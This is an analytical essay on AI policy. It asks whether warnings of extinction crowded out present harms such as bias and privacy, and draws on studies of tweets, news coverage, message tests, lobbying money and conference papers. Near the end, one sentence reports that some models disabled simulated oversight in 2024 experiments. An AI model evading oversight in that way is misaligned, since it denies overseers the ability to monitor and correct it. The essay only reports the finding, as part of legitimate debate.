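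Supporters of the extreme-risk view also had good access. All three witnesses at the second hearing, Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had publicly warned of catastrophic risks. Bengio and Russell had signed the letter asking for a pause, an idea Blumenthal dismissed at this hearing.

### Five million tweets and 1,477 from Congress

Most members of the public never testify, but politicians may notice what they talk about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared three sets of American texts from 2017 to 2019:

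- 4,895,518 tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI
- 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress
- 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence

Schiff used keyword lists to find texts about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. A text could cover more than one topic. About 19% of the public's tweets discussed innovation and 5% discussed ethics.

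The next step was to test whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. A simple comparison would be misleading, because interest in AI was rising everywhere, and any two rising series look related. Schiff therefore used a method called ARIMA, which can examine changes from one week to the next. In the version used for the public's influence on Congress, the calculation amounts to this:

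ΔCₜ = β × ΔPₜ + eₜ + θ × eₜ₋₁

Here ΔCₜ is the change in the number of tweets from Congress in week *t*, and ΔPₜ is the change in the number from the public. The two *e* terms are the unexplained changes this week and last week, and θ measures how much of last week's unexplained change carries over. β, the number of interest, measures how much Congress's tweeting changes with the public's.

The table shows the results as percentages of the usual weekly number of tweets from Congress. Each figure is the increase associated with a rise of one standard deviation (a typical large swing) in the public's tweets or the newspaper's articles.

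| Subject | After a rise in public tweets | After a rise in *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% | 13.1% |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 13.1% (not significant) | 13.6% (not significant) |
| Competition | 3.7% (not significant) | 3.7% (not significant) |

In the other direction, a similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public, which makes it less likely that the public was just following politicians.

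Schiff checked the results with a second method, vector autoregression, which uses the previous two weeks of all three series to predict each one. This method allows each series to influence the others, as when a newspaper article draws the attention of both the public and Congress. The pattern was much the same. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

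Neither method can prove that the public caused Congress to act, because both put events in order but can't rule out a cause that nobody measured. For example, if a computer beats a champion at a game on Monday, enthusiasts might tweet about it that day and a senator on Wednesday. The senator would seem to follow the enthusiasts, even though both were reacting to the game. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical citizens, and many probably work in technology.

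The statistically insignificant result for ethics does not rule out an effect, because Congress averaged only about two tweets a week on the subject, too few to detect a modest one. The trends are more informative. The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have got most of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public. Researchers and rights groups are plausible sources, since they were very active in those years, but Schiff did not measure their influence.

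### The messages that moved people

Campaigners can also try to change what the public cares about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give everything a high score.

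Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last, though adults aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health average.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The ranking of weapons of mass destruction gives some support to the last reason. Those weapons also threaten mass death, but they are familiar, and they ranked higher than extinction.

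The test measured which messages people preferred to others, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. It did not record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. In separate focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns, and they want to mobilise the public to support AI regulation. They were arguing for campaigns about jobs and children, and the test supports that strategy. But they also believe extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

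These preferences would have put jobs and children near the top of officials' 2023 lists, but the Bletchley Declaration did not mention job loss or harm to children. Public opinion may have been different in 2023, but the organisers more likely relied on experts and companies. The focus on children came later, with the state laws on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until the press covered chatbot-related suicides in August 2025.

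### Lasting influence and election money

The extreme-risk coalition found it easier to change lists of AI harms than to change laws. *Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, argues that the movement failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country. It had much of what political scientists expect of a successful network of experts, including shared knowledge and contacts in government, but competition between the two powers hindered it. American officials were receptive under Biden, then turned towards deregulation and adopting AI. Chinese officials consulted experts but put national security and ideological conformity first.

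This judgement fits binding law better than it fits the lists. Trump's Action Plan and the second version of China's framework, both published after the thesis, still covered the control of AI systems. Great-power competition may even have helped keep some harms on the lists, since a government that fears a rival's cyberattacks has its own reasons to study them.

Election spending is a newer route to influence. Trippenbach and colleagues note that supporters of light regulation set up several political action committees, following the example of the cryptocurrency industry. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

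This money came too late to explain the lists of 2015 to 2025, but it is a test of how much companies can achieve by spending. Leading the Future had far more money than its opponents, yet in 2026 the Trump administration moved towards checking models before release. The September accord was voluntary, so companies did better at shaping the form of the rules than their direction.

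## Did talk of extinction push present harms aside?

Talk of extinction crowded out present harms in a few speeches and summit programmes, but there is little sign that it did so in public opinion, the news or research on AI ethics. Critics of the 2023 warnings had feared a broader shift, in which time and money spent on a hypothetical catastrophe would be taken from people whom AI was already hurting. If they were right, that shift could explain why discrimination and privacy disappeared from some lists.

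### The critics' case

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a philosopher's reply, reports that they compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI. An essay in the science magazine Undark notes that Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome.

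Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The article begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a better method, which is to talk about a much larger future danger. This makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. The executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 did not pause, and the EU was negotiating an AI Act at the time that threatened their profits. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed that talking about future danger worked.

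Some of this history is wrong. Kayser-Bril writes that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the White House council described human extinction that October before setting it aside. Non-profit groups, not companies, organised both open letters of 2023. One of those groups, the Future of Life Institute, later helped shape binding rules for the largest models, which would be surprising if the warnings were a campaign to delay regulation. Companies could still have benefited from warnings they did not organise, so their motives matter less than whether the warnings pushed present harms aside.

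"Distraction" could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that journalists write less about them, that funders and researchers neglect them, or that lawmakers drop them. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways attention might work. If the total attention available for AI's dangers is fixed, attention to extinction reduces attention to bias. But if warnings about extinction make people take AI's dangers more seriously in general, the total grows, and work on bias may gain too. Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on extreme risks, considers it an empirical question which model is right.

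### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Each group saw five headlines, with opening lines, on one subject, which was either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

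Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms.

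| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

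Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

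In the third experiment, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but gave the two about the same score for impact. Häggström also describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems.

The critics were worried about months of news coverage, and a few headlines are a weak substitute for that. A rating scale also lets people give every danger a high score, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page.

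### What the press wrote

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it. Software labeled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

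Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Part of the increase came from specific misuses, such as fraud, but vague threats also rose, from roughly 15% of the sentences to 29%. Both kinds of danger were mentioned more often, as Häggström's second model would predict. But the articles stop on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they cannot show its effect on later coverage.

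The Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* covers 74 opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Of these, 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 were about long-term ones, and 32 did not have risk as a core argument. Pieces about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT, but those about short-term risks increased much more. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and no politician wrote any. The sample is small, and the researchers divided the articles among three readers, so the labels depend on individual judgement. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, though a colleague classified it.

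News from other countries shows a similar balance. In the articles from 27 countries that Allaham and colleagues studied, privacy problems appeared in 13.6%, discrimination in 13.0%, and existential risk in 7.2%.

Total coverage of AI risk was also growing. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Even if discrimination's share of that coverage had halved, it would still have appeared in about 12 times as large a share of the newspaper's articles. Newspaper space is limited, but the added coverage may have displaced subjects unrelated to AI.

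### Money and research

A 2023 review, cited by both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues, looked at how work on present harms fared after that spring's warnings about extinction. Online searches for the field's researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose, as did searches for the harms themselves, with the possible exception of copyright. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. This was more than twice the foundation's largest previous grant to the group. However, the review appeared within months of the warnings, which may have been too soon to see an effect on funding, because foundations can take that long to decide on a single grant.

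*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a longer record, based on 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify papers as ethics if they were mainly about harm to people, such as discrimination or privacy loss, and as safety if they were about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

| Accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 |
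|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |

Safety papers grew faster than ethics papers, which partly supports Silva's argument that safety has overshadowed ethics. But the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of the total did not fall. The critics have a better case when the three conferences devoted to ethics and society are left out. At the seven technical conferences that remain, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%.

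Of the 2,182 new safety papers, only 28 were mainly about topics linked to catastrophe, such as deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Eight papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva classes most work on bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. But Silva's main complaint is that a fast-growing field ignores racial harm, and that could be true even if safety research drew nothing away from ethics research.

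These figures can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Ethics research might have grown faster, or the extra money might have gone to something else. Britain's AI taskforce is an example of the second, since its move towards safety took money from building AI capabilities, not from work on present harms.

### Did any law drop a present harm?

None of the main laws and orders of 2023 and 2024 clearly removed a present harm to make room for an extreme one. Biden's Order 14110 covered both kinds, and the EU kept the AI Act's rules on hiring, credit and policing when it added systemic risk. In California, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. One of his objections was that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised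 ones.

Kayser-Bril offers Ursula von der Leyen as a counterexample. In a September 2023 speech, she quoted the extinction statement and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that she then pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But in the same speech she had asked legislators to adopt the Act quickly. The amendment that postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 took effect in July 2026, nearly three years after the speech, according to *The National Law Review*. The delay hurts people whom biased hiring software rejects. But the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so it was not a general retreat from addressing present harms.

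The clearest deletions came in 2025, when many officials had stopped talking about extinction. The Paris signatories left out bias and privacy as well as the severe risks, and the White House attacked "misinformation" and diversity for partisan reasons. If talk of extinction had been keeping present harms off the lists, those harms should have come back once it faded.

It is more plausible that talk of extinction displaced present harms in texts and meetings with a narrow scope. The organisers of the Bletchley summit left discrimination to other forums, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report did the same with bias and privacy. The EU's code of practice is a less clear case. Discrimination was dropped from its main list, but the extreme risks had been on that list since the first draft, so their addition was not the cause. Company frameworks built around catastrophes may still have made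 discrimination easier to drop.

### Is the argument sound?

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- executives who dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation
- companies that steer public discussion towards the future
- politicians who legislate for AI that does not yet exist

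The next step in the argument is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were prominent in policy debates, but they already had money and power, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down their products' dangers. Frightening politicians would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this, because the American government restricted the company's models soon after Anthropic publicised their hacking abilities.

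Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may help with discrimination but do nothing about extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

Whether it is wrong to divert attention also depends on how serious the other danger is. Price argues that people should take worse possible disasters seriously at lower probabilities. He suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for a technology that might end the species. One objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution if somebody imagined a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine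 learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects such estimates, arguing that neither self-improving AI nor strategic misalignment has appeared after 60 years of predictions. That claim was too strong even when it was published, because some models had disabled simulated oversight in 2024 experiments. Still, people who think extinction is almost impossible will consider any time spent on it wasted, whether or not work on bias suffers.

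### The limited time of ministers

The critics' best reply is that surveys of the public are the wrong test. According to the essay in Undark, people could in theory deal with both kinds of danger, but money and attention are limited in practice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, or to regulators' attention. A voter can worry about extinction and bias at once, but a minister with one hour for AI has to divide it, and a regulator with one vacancy may have to choose between a discrimination lawyer and a biologist.

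A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The speeches of 2023 partly support the critics, since von der Leyen and Sunak both left out several present harms. But the Bletchley summit's emphasis on extreme risks prompted Kamala Harris to reply about present harms, and her reply probably got more attention because of the summit. Ministers' diaries, regulators' staffing and the agendas of cabinet committees would be better evidence than speeches or surveys, but none of these studies examined them.
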